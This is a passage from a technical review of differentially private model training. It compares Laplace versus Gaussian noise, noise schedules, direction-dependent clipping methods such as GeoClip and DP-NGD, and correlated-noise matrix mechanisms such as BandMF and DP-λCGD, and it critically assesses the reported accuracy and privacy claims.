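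| Task | ε | Gaussian | LAP2 | Laplace with ℓ1 clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.42 | 97.27 | 96.82 | 51.82 |
| MNIST | 0.13 | 87.44 | 78.96 | 10.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.13 | 72.58 | 70.03 | 14.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 96.90 | 98.18 | 47.04 |
| SST-2 | 1.16 | 89.65 | 83.32 | 50.21 |
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 87.16 | 87.88 | 48.97 |
| QNLI | 0.93 | 82.17 | 82.87 | 50.18 |
| QNLI | 0.52 | 80.41 | 60.87 | 49.97 |

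ℓ1 clipping fails as expected. On the two language tasks, which have two possible answers each, the models do no better than guessing. LAP2 improves enormously on this, and the improvement is believable, since Laplace noise with ℓ2 clipping needs only moderately more noise than the Gaussian when someone accounts for it properly.

The evidence that LAP2 beats the Gaussian is much weaker. In its best-known result, on SST-2 at ε = 0.54, LAP2 leads by 0.72 points. That is 13 of the 1,821 test sentences, less than the uncertainty from the size of the test set alone. On QNLI, at almost the same budget, the same model scores 19.5 points lower with LAP2 than with the Gaussian. LAP2's accuracy on SST-2 also drops from 89.1% at ε = 0.91 to 83.3% at ε = 1.16, although the larger budget permits less noise. These swings suggest that chance or tuning affected the results more than the shape of the noise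 did.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian beat LAP2 at all five privacy budgets tested. On MNIST, its lead grew from 0.45 points at ε = 3.42 to 8.5 points at ε = 0.13. These results are contrary to Mohammady and colleagues' description of LAP2 as particularly strong when privacy is tight. They fit the calculation above, in which LAP2's accountant requires about 2.7 times the Gaussian's noise for a network of this size.

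The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the same calculation. That run used q = 0.0167 and 900 steps with δ = 10⁻⁵. For ε = 0.5, the approximation of Sander and colleagues gives the Gaussian a σ of about 4.9, well on the safe side of the wall. LAP2 should then need more than three times as much noise by its own accountant, even for a transformer with only five million parameters, yet it scored 1.3 points higher. The extra noise is unlikely to have raised accuracy, so either the Gaussian run had worse settings or the Laplace noise was smaller than the accountant requires.

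The Gaussian baseline and LAP2 may not have been tuned equally well. The paper lists one clipping threshold and one learning rate for each image dataset, not separate values for each kind of noise. A reviewer of the earlier version objected that the Gaussian noise was not optimised independently. In the draft rebuttal, the team agreed and said that LAP2 still won when they reran the baselines.

LAP2's largest reported gains come from a text-generation task, in which DistilGPT-2, a small language model, turns tables of restaurant data into sentences. At ε = 1.2, LAP2 scored 28.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 23.4 for the Gaussian. At ε = 0.4, LAP2 scored 26.9 and the Gaussian 16.2. When the noise is already high, cutting the privacy budget to a third should require roughly three times the noise from either distribution, so it is odd that only the Gaussian's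 score dropped sharply. Repeating the experiment with both noises tuned separately, and with b/C entered into a standard accountant, would show whether any of this gain is real.

Mohammady and colleagues recommend LAP2 mainly for small and medium networks such as ResNet-18, because adding moments over millions of coordinates inflates its privacy bound. But in their experiments, LAP2 beat the Gaussian only when fine-tuning pretrained transformers. The Gaussian always did better on the small networks trained from scratch.

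## Varying the noise scale over training steps and over directions

Changing the shape of the noise gains little in large models. Other methods keep the Gaussian shape but vary its scale across training steps or across directions in parameter space. They still draw the noise independently at each step.

### The best schedule for a fixed budget

Zero-concentrated differential privacy measures the cost of a release by the smallest ρ for which its Rényi divergence is at most ρα at every order α. Without sampling, a run with Gaussian noise costs

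ρ = Σ 1/(2σ_t²),

where σ_t is the noise multiplier at step t. With full batches, any two schedules with the same total give the same (ε, δ) guarantee.

Suppose that the noise at step t adds a_t·σ_t² to the final loss. If ρ_t = 1/(2σ_t²) is the part of the budget spent on that step, the added loss is a_t/(2ρ_t). At the best schedule, moving a little budget from one step to another cannot help, so the derivative −a_t/(2ρ_t²) must be the same for every step. This gives

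ρ_t ∝ √a_t, or equivalently σ_t² ∝ 1/√a_t.

Suppose there are two steps, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 9, and a budget of ρ = 0.25 (ε ≈ 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵). Equal noise means σ = 2 at both steps, and the added loss is 1 × 4 + 9 × 4 = 40. The best schedule gives the second step three times as much of the budget as the first. The variances become 8 and 2.67 (σ₁ = 2.83 and σ₂ = 1.63), and the added loss falls by 20% to 8 + 24 = 32.

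For any number of steps, the best schedule reduces the added loss by a fraction c²/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the values √a_t divided by their mean. If c is 0.2, the reduction is about 4%. The reduction is large only when noise matters much more at some steps than at others.

Such differences arise partly because the learning rate multiplies the noise, and so enters a_t as a square. They also arise because later steps shrink or amplify the noise added earlier. Where the loss curves upwards, later steps pull the parameters back and early noise fades, so late steps should get more of the privacy budget. Early steps should get more where the loss curves downwards, because later steps then amplify their noise.

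### Schedules computed before training

Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to Spend Privacy*, treat the choice of noise schedule as a control problem in which the model's parameters are the state and the noise variances are the controls. They choose the variances to minimise what they call the tracking error, the expected squared distance between the final parameters and those the same training would reach without noise. This is only a proxy for accuracy, since two models can have very different parameters and still predict equally well.

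They prove that every locally optimal schedule uses the whole privacy budget. No step follows the last one to correct its noise, so using any leftover budget there always lowers the tracking error. Their algorithm starts from equal noise at every step and simulates noisy training runs on public data. A backward pass through each simulated run calculates how much the noise at each step affects the result. The algorithm then multiplies each step's budget by a factor that raises or lowers it, rescales the budgets to the fixed total, and repeats.

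The resulting schedules differ between tasks. For a logistic regression with a constant learning rate, the algorithm moved privacy budget to later steps, but this lowered the tracking error by less than 2% compared with equal noise. For a small Fashion-MNIST classifier with a constant learning rate, the best schedule was almost uniform and the gain was below 0.02%. When the learning rate jumped partway through training, the schedule put much more of the budget after the jump and cut the tracking error by 27.45%. At ρ = 0.25, this raised test accuracy from 68.61% to 69.43%, closing about a third of the gap to the accuracy without noise.

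Most of this improvement needs no optimisation. A simple rule that makes each step's budget proportional to its learning rate cut the tracking error by 27.47% in the same task and reached nearly the same accuracy. The full algorithm did better than this rule when training a new classifier on top of a frozen network with a constant learning rate, lowering the tracking error by 4.3% at ρ = 0.25 and 7.7% at ρ = 0.5. Its average advantage over the square-root formula, with a_t estimated from a noiseless run, was not statistically significant.

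The noise schedule can itself leak private information. If a trainer lowers the noise whenever the private gradients become small, an observer who sees the schedule learns something about those gradients. Biccari and Song prove that a schedule chosen from independent data adds no privacy loss, but one chosen from the private data must come from a differentially private procedure, whose privacy loss adds to that of training. In their experiments, they used public records to set every schedule before they used the private ones.

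They also leave out the privacy gained from sampling batches, which changes the best schedule. With a small sampling rate, each step's privacy loss follows the earlier factor e^(1/σ²) − 1, which rises faster than 1/σ² as the noise falls. In the two-step example, the schedule with variances 8 and 2.67 has a total privacy loss 3.5% higher than equal noise at σ = 2. If we halve both standard deviations, the loss is 20% higher than with equal noise at σ = 1. The best schedule near the privacy wall is therefore closer to equal noise, and the possible gain is smaller.

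*StraightDP* (2026) tests a larger image generator. It groups the training steps by the stage of image generation they train, and gives each group its own clipping threshold and noise multiplier. This showed no clear benefit, since the effect was no larger than the variation between random seeds.

### Uneven noise requires uneven clipping

Directions differ from steps because a record can choose, so to speak, the worst one. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ_i in coordinate i, and one record shifts the sum by the vector s. The privacy loss then depends only on

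s₁²/σ₁² + s₂²/σ₂² + … + s_d²/σ_d².

After ordinary clipping, one example can shift the gradient sum by any vector s of length up to C. The worst case is a shift along the coordinate with the least noise, so the noise in that coordinate alone determines the privacy guarantee. Adding more noise to the other coordinates makes the model less accurate without improving the guarantee.

Do and Alabi (2026), in *Diffusion Sensitivity Geometry and Strong Duality for Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, state the general problem. They look for the noise covariance matrix Σ, which gives the variance in every direction, that

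minimises the weighted squared error, subject to sᵀΣ⁻¹s ≤ r for every possible shift s,

where r is set by the privacy budget. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that standard solvers can handle, and its dual problem certifies that a solution is optimal. They apply it to an idealised image generator whose output is a weighted average of training records. If the records come from a public list of m possibilities, at most m(m − 1) shifts need checking, and uneven noise can pay off. If s can be any vector of length C, the constraint demands a variance of at least C²/r in every direction. Equal noise meets this exactly, so nothing can improve on it.

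To use uneven noise in DP-SGD, one therefore has to restrict the shifts themselves:

1. Multiply each example's gradient by an invertible matrix M.
2. Clip the result to length 1.
3. Add up the clipped vectors and add equal Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate.
4. Multiply by M⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates.

In the original coordinates, this clips gradients to an ellipsoid instead of a ball and stretches the noise to the same shape. The privacy calculation is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD with multiplier σ, as long as M does not depend on the current batch. If it did, one record could change M and therefore the transformed gradients of all the other records. To avoid this, *DP-KFC* computes its transformation from the current model and synthetic random inputs, and *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) uses only quantities that are already private.

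### How much uneven clipping can save

Pichapati, Suresh and colleagues (2019), in *AdaCliP*, worked out the best scaling when M only stretches individual coordinates. Let s_i now be the standard deviation of the examples' gradients in coordinate i, and let b_i be the factor by which the method divides that coordinate after subtracting the mean. The noise in the original coordinates has total variance σ²·Σ b_i². To limit clipping, they hold the average squared length of the transformed gradients, Σ s_i²/b_i², at a fixed value γ. The best choice is

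b_i² ∝ s_i, with total noise variance σ²·(Σ s_i)²/γ.

Suppose that 10 of 100 coordinates have a spread of 10 and the rest have a spread of 1. Equal scaling gives a total variance of 100 × 1,090 = 109,000, in units of σ²/γ, while the best scaling gives 190² = 36,100. This reduces the variance by 67% and the standard deviation by 42%, far more than changing the shape of the noise could. The optimality theorem for the Gaussian does not rule this out, because it assumes that a record can shift the sum equally far in every direction.

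Full whitening, which divides every coordinate by its own spread, gives a total noise variance of 109,000, exactly the same as equal scaling.

The saving comes with heavier clipping of unusual records. In the example, a centred gradient along a low-spread coordinate is clipped at 42% of the length that equal scaling would allow, while one along a high-spread coordinate can be 32% longer. Few gradients point mainly along low-spread coordinates, but those that do lose more of their influence on the model.

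Ignoring the curvature of the loss when adding up the noise variance over all directions is less of a problem than it seems. Noise raises the loss more in a steep direction, but later steps also correct it faster. With a small constant learning rate η, these two effects cancel once training has settled, so gradient noise of variance v adds about ηv/4 to the loss in any steep direction.

### GeoClip: learning the directions from released gradients

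The directions in which the gradient is large or small rarely match single parameters, so *GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) lets M rotate the gradient as well as stretch it. If λ_i is the variance of the gradients along the i-th principal direction, the best M divides the gradient's component in that direction by a factor proportional to λ_i^(1/4), which is the AdaCliP rule in rotated coordinates.

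GeoClip estimates the mean and covariance of the gradients from running averages of the noisy gradients that training has already released. This is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss and needs no public data. The table gives test accuracies in percent, with the number of trained parameters in brackets. The "adaptive threshold" method adjusts only the clipping length during training.

| Task | ε | DP-SGD | Adaptive threshold | AdaCliP | GeoClip |
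|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (62) | 0.67 | 77.32 | 81.41 | 84.90 | 87.87 |
| Breast cancer (62) | 0.87 | 85.95 | 92.28 | 87.71 | 93.63 |
| Android malware (484) | 0.26 | 88.04 | 77.84 | 88.35 | 90.77 |
| Android malware (484) | 0.67 | 90.57 | 81.86 | 90.23 | 92.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, last layer (510) | 0.6 | 69.40 | 71.78 | 68.35 | 73.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST, last layer (510) | 1 | 69.83 | 72.09 | 69.24 | 73.09 |

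GeoClip had the highest average accuracy in every case. The breast cancer results are noisy because each test set has only about 57 records, so a single record changes accuracy by 1.75 points. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 1, GeoClip beat DP-SGD by 3.3 points. Adjusting the clipping length alone gained 2.3 of those points, so treating directions differently added at most about one point. GeoClip's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was the same at both privacy budgets, which suggests that privacy noise was no longer limiting it.

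These models are tiny, and the method gets harder to use as models grow, because a full covariance matrix for a million parameters has 10¹² entries. Gilani and colleagues offer a version that keeps only the 50 or 100 strongest directions, adds noise only within them, and discards the rest of the gradient. They tested it on models with up to 2,570 parameters.

The released gradients also contain the noise added at earlier steps, and in a large model this noise would dominate the estimated covariance. GeoClip makes the new noise variance proportional to the square root of the estimated variance. If the estimate mostly reflects old noise, each update shrinks the differences in noise between directions. The method should then drift back towards equal noise in every direction and would lose its advantage, though the privacy guarantee would still hold.

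### Natural gradient descent: curvature from public images

*Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the transformation from public data instead. Its method, DP-NGD, uses 500 images from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to estimate a curvature matrix F, which measures how strongly the model's predictions change when the parameters move in a given direction. It approximates F one layer at a time by combining two much smaller matrices. Estimating F doesn't use the private records, so the whole privacy budget goes to the gradients.

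DP-NGD multiplies each gradient by F^(−1/2), clips it and adds equal noise in every direction. It then multiplies by F^(−1/2) again, whereas GeoClip would undo the transformation. Apart from the effect of clipping, the average update is the natural gradient F⁻¹g, which takes larger steps in flat directions and smaller ones in steep directions. The noise covariance is proportional to F⁻¹, so the noise becomes enormous in very flat directions. To prevent this, the method sets a lower limit on the curvature values. Without it, training diverged within a few steps.

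Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each method and ran every setting five times. AdaDPS, one of their baselines, uses the same public images to rescale each parameter separately. UTKFace is a dataset of face photographs. The table again gives test accuracies in percent.

| Task | ε | DP-SGD | AdaDPS | DP-NGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 58.16 | 59.25 | 60.78 |
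| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 80.42 | 80.62 | 81.09 |
| SVHN | 1 | 79.34 | 79.87 | 84.65 |
| SVHN | 8 | 88.60 | 89.98 | 92.67 |
| UTKFace | 1 | 57.53 | 58.75 | 62.95 |
| UTKFace | 8 | 74.17 | 75.58 | 76.22 |

At ε = 1, the gains on SVHN and UTKFace are large and well outside the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 the gain is small, and De and colleagues had already reached 81.4% accuracy using ordinary DP-SGD on a deeper network, without public data.

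Some of the improvement comes from natural gradient descent needing fewer steps, which leaves more of the privacy budget for each one, rather than from where the noise goes. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, DP-NGD took 360 steps to match the best accuracy that DP-SGD with pretraining on the public images reached in 840, although each step took nearly three times as long. An ablation at ε = 2 better isolates the effect of where clipping happens. Clipping and adding noise between the two multiplications gave 67.78% accuracy, compared with 61.25% for doing so before both and 64.54% for clipping after both.

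In another ablation, Li and colleagues used 20% of the privacy budget to estimate F from the private images instead of public data. Accuracy at ε = 2 fell from 67.78% to 56.12%, below the 65.86% of a baseline that used no curvature. The public estimate can be rough, however. On UTKFace at ε = 2, accuracy was 69.29% with 50 public images and 70.01% with 500.

Adding different amounts of noise in different directions helps when gradients vary much more in some directions than in others and the trainer can find those directions with little or no privacy loss. If gradients vary equally in all directions, the best ellipsoid is a ball, so the noise should be the same in every direction.

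### GeoDP: separate noise for direction and length

Duan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Optimizing Perturbation of DP-SGD Geometrically*, start from the observation that tuning C and the learning rate cannot reduce the noise in a gradient's direction. Their method, GeoDP, writes the averaged clipped gradient as one length and d − 1 angles, adds Gaussian noise to each, and converts the result back. With batch size B, the noise has standard deviation Cσ/B for the length and

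√(d + 2)·βπσ/B

for each angle. The factor β, between 0 and 1, stands for the share of all directions that the method protects. A smaller β means less noise.

The privacy claim fails for two reasons. First, Duan and colleagues prove only (ε, δ + δ′)-privacy for the direction, and their upper bound on δ′ is 1 − β. At β = 0.1, which they use for most of their best results, that bound is 0.9. A method could meet such a guarantee while publishing a record in full nine times out of ten. They acknowledge that the direction has weaker privacy, but they also describe the guarantee as the same as DP-SGD's.

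Second, dividing by B would be correct for an average of the examples' angles, but GeoDP computes the angles of the averaged gradient, which one added record can change completely. Suppose the other clipped gradients nearly cancel and add up to C/2 along the first coordinate. A record that contributes −C along it reverses the direction, which changes the first angle by π. In the MNIST experiment with 21,840 parameters, B = 16,384, β = 0.1 and σ = 1, the noise in that angle has a standard deviation of 0.003. The change is about 1,100 times as large, so an attacker would see it at once. The trainer could legitimately protect only some directions by first forcing every example's contribution into the permitted range, but GeoDP has no step that does this.

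The accuracy comparisons give GeoDP and DP-SGD the same σ, but not the same privacy. In the MNIST experiment, GeoDP reached 98.04% and DP-SGD 95.52%. With β = 0.5 and half the batch size, GeoDP's accuracy fell to 60.31%, while DP-SGD reached 94.25%. On CIFAR-10, both methods used σ = 0.1 or less, a level at which even ordinary Gaussian noise gives no meaningful protection.

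## Noise correlated across training steps

The methods described so far draw fresh noise at every step, so noise builds up in the model. A trainer can instead subtract part of the earlier noise at later steps. The noise is still Gaussian, but less of it remains in the finished model.

### Subtracting earlier noise

Suppose a run has two steps, the clipping threshold is 1, and each record is used in only one step. DP-SGD adds noise z₁ and then z₂, each with variance 1 per coordinate. Ignoring the learning rate and batch size, the noise in the final model is z₁ + z₂, with variance 2. If the second step adds z₂ − ½z₁ instead, the noise in the final model is z₂ + ½z₁, with variance 1.25.

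The subtraction weakens privacy somewhat. An observer can cancel z₁ in the second noisy sum by adding half of the first. A record that shifted the first sum by 1 then produces a shift of 1 hidden by z₁ and a shift of ½ hidden by z₂. Together these are as easy to detect as a single shift of √1.25, or about 1.12. Restoring the original privacy therefore requires increasing the noise's standard deviation by 12%, which brings the final variance to 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56. This is still 22% below the variance of independent noise with the same privacy.

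*Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD* (2026) describes DP-FTRL, the method that introduced correlated noise to private training in 2021. DP-FTRL uses a tree of partial sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. It adds noise to each block's sum, then builds each running total from a few noisy blocks. Over 1,024 steps, a record that takes part once affects 11 blocks, and no running total needs more than 10. If independent noise has variance 1 per step, the noise variance of a running total is therefore at most 110 with the tree, while with independent noise it reaches 1,024.

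This guarantee does not depend on random batches, so it is useful in federated learning, where a model trains on many users' devices and the trainer cannot control which are available. Google has used later versions of the idea to train language models for its Gboard keyboard.

### The matrix form

Let the rows of a matrix G be the clipped gradient sums of the T steps. Let A be the T × T "workload" matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above. Then AG contains the running totals, which determine the model after each step. A matrix mechanism factors A as

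A = BC

and releases G + C⁻¹Z, where Z is independent Gaussian noise. In this section, C is a matrix, not the clipping threshold, which stays at 1. C⁻¹ determines how much of each earlier noise vector a step adds or subtracts. If C is the identity matrix, the method is ordinary DP-SGD.

Multiplying the release by C gives CG + Z, and anyone can reverse that multiplication, so both versions are equally private. CG + Z is a single Gaussian release, and its noise must be proportional to sens(C), the most that one record can change CG. Neighbouring datasets here are identical except that one record is blanked out in one of them, so that its gradient is always zero. The calculation treats the gradients as fixed, although each depends on earlier noisy steps. *Back to Square Roots* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) explains that, by an earlier theorem, the guarantee still holds for Gaussian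 noise.

The running totals carry the noise AC⁻¹Z = BZ. Designers usually choose C to minimise one of two quantities:

- the mean squared error over all steps, (1/T) · (sum of all squared entries of B) · sens(C)²;
- the maximum squared error, (largest sum of squares in any row of B) · sens(C)².

One simple choice is the square-root factorisation, which sets B = C so that C² = A. For four steps, C has 1 on the diagonal, then ½, ⅜ and 5/16 on the diagonals below. The corresponding numbers in C⁻¹ are 1, −½, −⅛ and −1/16, so the fourth step adds

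z₄ − ½z₃ − ⅛z₂ − (1/16)z₁.

If each record appears in only one batch, a record in the first batch has the largest effect, so sens(C)² = 1 + ¼ + 9/64 + 25/256 = 1.49. The table compares the variance in the model at equal privacy.

| After step | Independent noise | Square-root factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.21 |
| Mean | 2.50 | 1.91 |

The first model is noisier, but the last has 45% less variance. The advantage grows with the length of the run. After 1,024 steps in a single pass through the data, the variance is about 10.7 instead of 1,024.

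The advantage of correlated noise shrinks when records take part repeatedly, because a record's contributions to CG add up. If a record can take part in steps 1 and 3 of the example, the mean squared error is 4.87 with correlated noise and 5.00 with independent noise. If it can take part in all four steps, correlated noise does worse, with an error of 14.8 compared with 10. Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026) prove in *DP-λCGD* that with full batches, the mean squared error is lowest when the noise is independent across steps and its scale follows the square-root rule for schedules. Varying the scale this way lowers the root-mean-square error by about 6%.

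### The optimal error and its memory cost

*Back to Square Roots* also establishes how low the error can go over several epochs. Suppose each record takes part k times, with at least b steps between one participation and the next. Then the root-mean-square error of any factorisation is at least of the order

√k · log T + k.

With independent noise, the error is of order √(kT). Kalinin and colleagues reach the lower bound with the banded inverse square root (BISR), which keeps only the first p diagonals of C⁻¹ from the square-root factorisation. With p = 3, each step adds z_t − ½z_(t−1) − ⅛z_(t−2). If training also uses weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, the optimal error falls to order √k.

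The number of diagonals affects memory use because each stored noise vector is as large as the model. For a model with a billion parameters, one vector takes about 4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A general factorisation may need a vector for every past step, while a method whose C⁻¹ has p diagonals needs only the last p − 1. Banded matrix factorisation (BandMF) instead restricts C to p diagonals and also stores only p − 1 vectors, but its error is high when p is small.

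BISR reaches the optimal order only when p grows roughly like b·log b, so for small p, Kalinin and colleagues optimise the entries of C⁻¹ directly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 9, both inverse-banded methods produced more accurate models than DP-SGD, and clearly more accurate models than BandMF with equally few diagonals. The optimised version had a lower calculated error than BISR but did not produce a more accurate model.

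### DP-λCGD: one parameter and no stored noise

DP-λCGD keeps only two diagonals and adds

z_t − λz_(t−1), with λ between 0 and 1.

DP-λCGD regenerates the previous noise vector when it needs it instead of storing it. The noise comes from a pseudorandom generator whose output depends entirely on a small internal state, so saving that state is enough to reproduce the vector. For the larger models tested, with up to 632 million parameters, this added at most about 2% to the running time. Storing the vector in main memory and moving it to the graphics processor added up to 78% in some tests.

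With the best λ, the error is of order √k · T^(1/4) + k, which is worse than the optimum but much better than with independent noise. Kalinin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs with batches of 128 and δ = 10⁻⁵. DP-λCGD was more accurate than DP-SGD at every privacy budget from ε = 0.25 to ε = 8, and about as accurate as BISR with 16 diagonals. It also beat DP-SGD at most budgets when they fine-tuned BERT-base on film reviews and ViT-base on CIFAR-100 with batches of 512. The results are averages of three runs.

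In the CIFAR-10 comparison, DP-SGD had the advantage of a sampling scheme with a slightly stronger privacy guarantee. DP-λCGD benefited from more tuning, over ten values of λ as well as the eight learning rates tried for both methods. The batch size is a bigger concern. Gaponov and colleagues got their best private results on CIFAR-10 with batches of 5,000 to 10,000, and the calculated optimal λ moves towards zero as batches grow. The test therefore does not show how much DP-λCGD would improve on DP-SGD at DP-SGD's best batch size. But when the batch size stayed at 1,024, the best λ rose with the number of epochs, so long runs can still benefit.

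The most accurate models also used a smaller λ than the error formulas give. The mean-error formula never gives a larger λ than the maximum-error formula, but its values were still too large after accounting for random batches. The sum 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ), was typically two to four times smaller at the best λ than at the calculated one.

### Using the curvature of the loss

Both error formulas assume that noise stays in the model until a later step subtracts it, but later gradients also correct some of it. Gu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature*, account for this correction when they choose the matrix.

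Take a quadratic loss whose curvature in some direction is μ, with learning rate η. Noise from the first step moves the parameters, which changes the next gradient, and the second step then removes a fraction ημ of the displacement. If that step also subtracts λz₁, the noise left after two steps is, up to the factor −η,

z₂ + (1 − ημ − λ) · z₁.

At equal privacy, the best λ for the final model is (1 − ημ)/2. In a flat direction, this is ½, which gives the 22% reduction in the earlier example. When ημ = ½, the best λ is ¼ and the reduction is 10%. This probably helps explain why DP-λCGD worked best with a smaller λ than the error formulas gave.

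For T steps and many directions, the noise raises the expected final loss by

(η²/2) · Σ_i μ_i · E[ ( Σ_t (1 − ημ_i)^(T−t) · n_(t,i) )² ],

where n_(t,i) is the correlated noise that step t adds in direction i. This is exact for a quadratic loss. Gu and colleagues minimise it over banded matrices C whose columns all have length 1, which is a convex problem. They call the method NoiseCurve. For other losses they prove a similar bound on the size of the gradients during training. They do not minimise that bound, because a useless model can also have small gradients.

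NoiseCurve needs only the list of curvatures μ_i, which it estimates from unlabelled public data. It gives the public examples random labels, trains on them and measures the curvature of the resulting model. Random labels make the model as uncertain as possible. In logistic regression, curvature is greatest when the model is most uncertain, so the estimate is an upper bound for every other setting of the parameters. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet as the public data, the estimate was too low only early in training, by a factor of at most 1.25.

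The table gives test scores in percent at δ = 10⁻⁵. ChestX-ray14 is a set of medical images, scored with a metric where random guessing gets 50. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Task | ε | DP-SGD | BandMF | NoiseCurve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 1 | 48.67 | 49.17 | 49.80 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 5 | 54.64 | 55.39 | 58.08 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer of ResNet152 | 5 | 78.31 | 78.35 | 80.14 |
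| ChestX-ray14, ViT | 8 | 59.21 | 62.55 | 64.52 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 2 | 46.17 | 50.72 | 53.87 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 8 | 63.77 | 69.57 | 73.41 |

NoiseCurve had the highest average in every case. On the larger models at ε = 2 and above, all of its runs beat every run of the other methods wherever the models did better than guessing. The gains were smallest at ε = 1, where they were not statistically significant on a VGG network.

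The absolute accuracies are modest, however. The Gaussian baseline of Rinberg and colleagues scored higher on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 than NoiseCurve's small network did at ε = 5, so the choice of network can matter more than the correlation. Gu and colleagues could match BandMF's published accuracy only by tuning on the test data, though they tuned on separate validation data for the results above. Estimating the curvature still takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

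### Correlated noise with random batches

Random batches help independent noise much more than correlated noise. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that when privacy is strict, independent noise with random batches can beat correlated noise without them. The table shows the root-mean-square errors that Kalinin and colleagues calculated for their CIFAR-10 setting. In the table, BandMF has as many diagonals as an epoch has batches.

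| Noise | ε = 8, fixed batches | ε = 8, random batches | ε = 1, random batches | ε = 0.25, random batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83.9 | 21.8 | 40.1 | 100.3 |
| DP-λCGD, λ = 0.9 | 19.7 | 13.3 | 33.7 | 97.7 |
| BandMF | 7.8 | 5.8 | 35.9 | 128.8 |

At ε = 8, random batches reduce the error of independent noise by 74% but the error of BandMF by only 25%. At ε = 0.25, BandMF's error is 28% larger than that of independent noise, and DP-λCGD's advantage is under 3%.

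With correlated noise, a record that takes part once leaves traces in several later outputs, and an attacker can combine them to work out whether the record was in that batch. An accountant therefore cannot add up the privacy losses of single steps as if they were independent. LAP2's accounting contains a similar error because it treats coordinates that share a batch as independent.

The earliest solution for BandMF splits the data into b parts and samples each batch from the next part in turn. If C has b diagonals, a record's participations then affect separate groups of outputs, and the ordinary accountant for sampled Gaussian noise applies to those groups. Each part is b times smaller than the whole dataset, so batches of the same size require a sampling rate b times higher. At high noise, the privacy loss grows with the square of the sampling rate, so even with T/b groups instead of T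 steps, the total is b times larger. The noise must therefore grow by a factor of √b, and the correlation helps only if it cancels more noise than this adds.

Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, remove the fixed parts. Each step samples from the whole dataset but leaves out any record that took part in the previous b − 1 steps. They prove that this gives better privacy than the older scheme at low noise and approaches the older scheme's privacy at high noise. A record can have exponentially many participation patterns, so they calculate the probability of an output by tracking only how many steps remain until the record is available again. They then estimate δ by simulating outputs. In their experiments, including on CIFAR-10, the new scheme did better at large ε. The older scheme appeared better at small ε only because the simulation requires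 a safety margin.

Another scheme, balls-in-bins, assigns each record to one random batch and reuses that assignment in every epoch. Each record then has only as many possible participation patterns as there are batches in an epoch, so simulation works for any non-negative matrix C, including the one in DP-λCGD. But the number of simulated outputs grows in proportion to 1/δ, and the result holds only with high probability unless the algorithm may sometimes refuse to give an output.

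Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026), in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation*, provide two accountants for balls-in-bins that need no simulation. The first computes the exact Rényi divergence for removing a record when C has few diagonals, and bounds it otherwise. It nearly matched the simulated values for ε above roughly 2 to 4. The second sets aside the unlikely outputs that reveal too much about which batch held the record, adds their probability to δ, and applies a standard accountant to the rest. It was tighter than the first for ε up to 1, except in runs of several epochs with independent noise. Computing the exact Rényi divergence for an arbitrary matrix is as hard as some of the hardest counting problems in computer science, so large models will probably still be trained with matrices that have a simple structure.

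### How often correlated noise beats DP-SGD

The comparisons above come from researchers testing their own methods. *Benchmarking Differential Privacy Optimizers* (Zaki, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, is more independent. Zaki ran DP-SGD and the matrix methods with the same learning rates and batch sizes, at ε = 1 and ε = 10, on three tasks: one epoch of classification on Fashion-MNIST, 30 epochs of classification on CIFAR-10, and 30 epochs of training an image generator on Fashion-MNIST.

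The standard factorisation, chosen for the lowest mean squared error, beat DP-SGD in two of the six comparisons, both classification at ε = 10. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, it reached 62% accuracy compared with 56% for DP-SGD, but at ε = 1 it reached 45% compared with 50%. A "convergence-aware" version, which mainly counts the noise accumulated since a recent restart point, beat DP-SGD in five of the six comparisons. On CIFAR-10 it reached 67% at ε = 10 and 56% at ε = 1.

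At ε = 1, the convergence-aware version is surprisingly accurate, matching DP-SGD at ε = 10. Only DP-SGD benefited from random batches in this benchmark. For 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 1,024, independent noise needs a σ of about 3 with random batches and about 20 without, so the correlation had to make up a factor of nearly seven just to match DP-SGD. The implementation may have added too little noise. Zaki replaced A with a reweighted matrix and changed nothing else in the method. If the program also used the reweighted matrix to generate the noise, the noise in most steps was too small by a factor of √τ, where τ is the number of steps between restarts.

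The matrix results also come from one run per setting, and DP-SGD's 56% at ε = 10 is far below De and colleagues' 81.4% at ε ≈ 8. The benchmark supports using correlated noise when ε is large or random batches are impractical. At ε = 1, only the convergence-aware version provides evidence for correlated noise.
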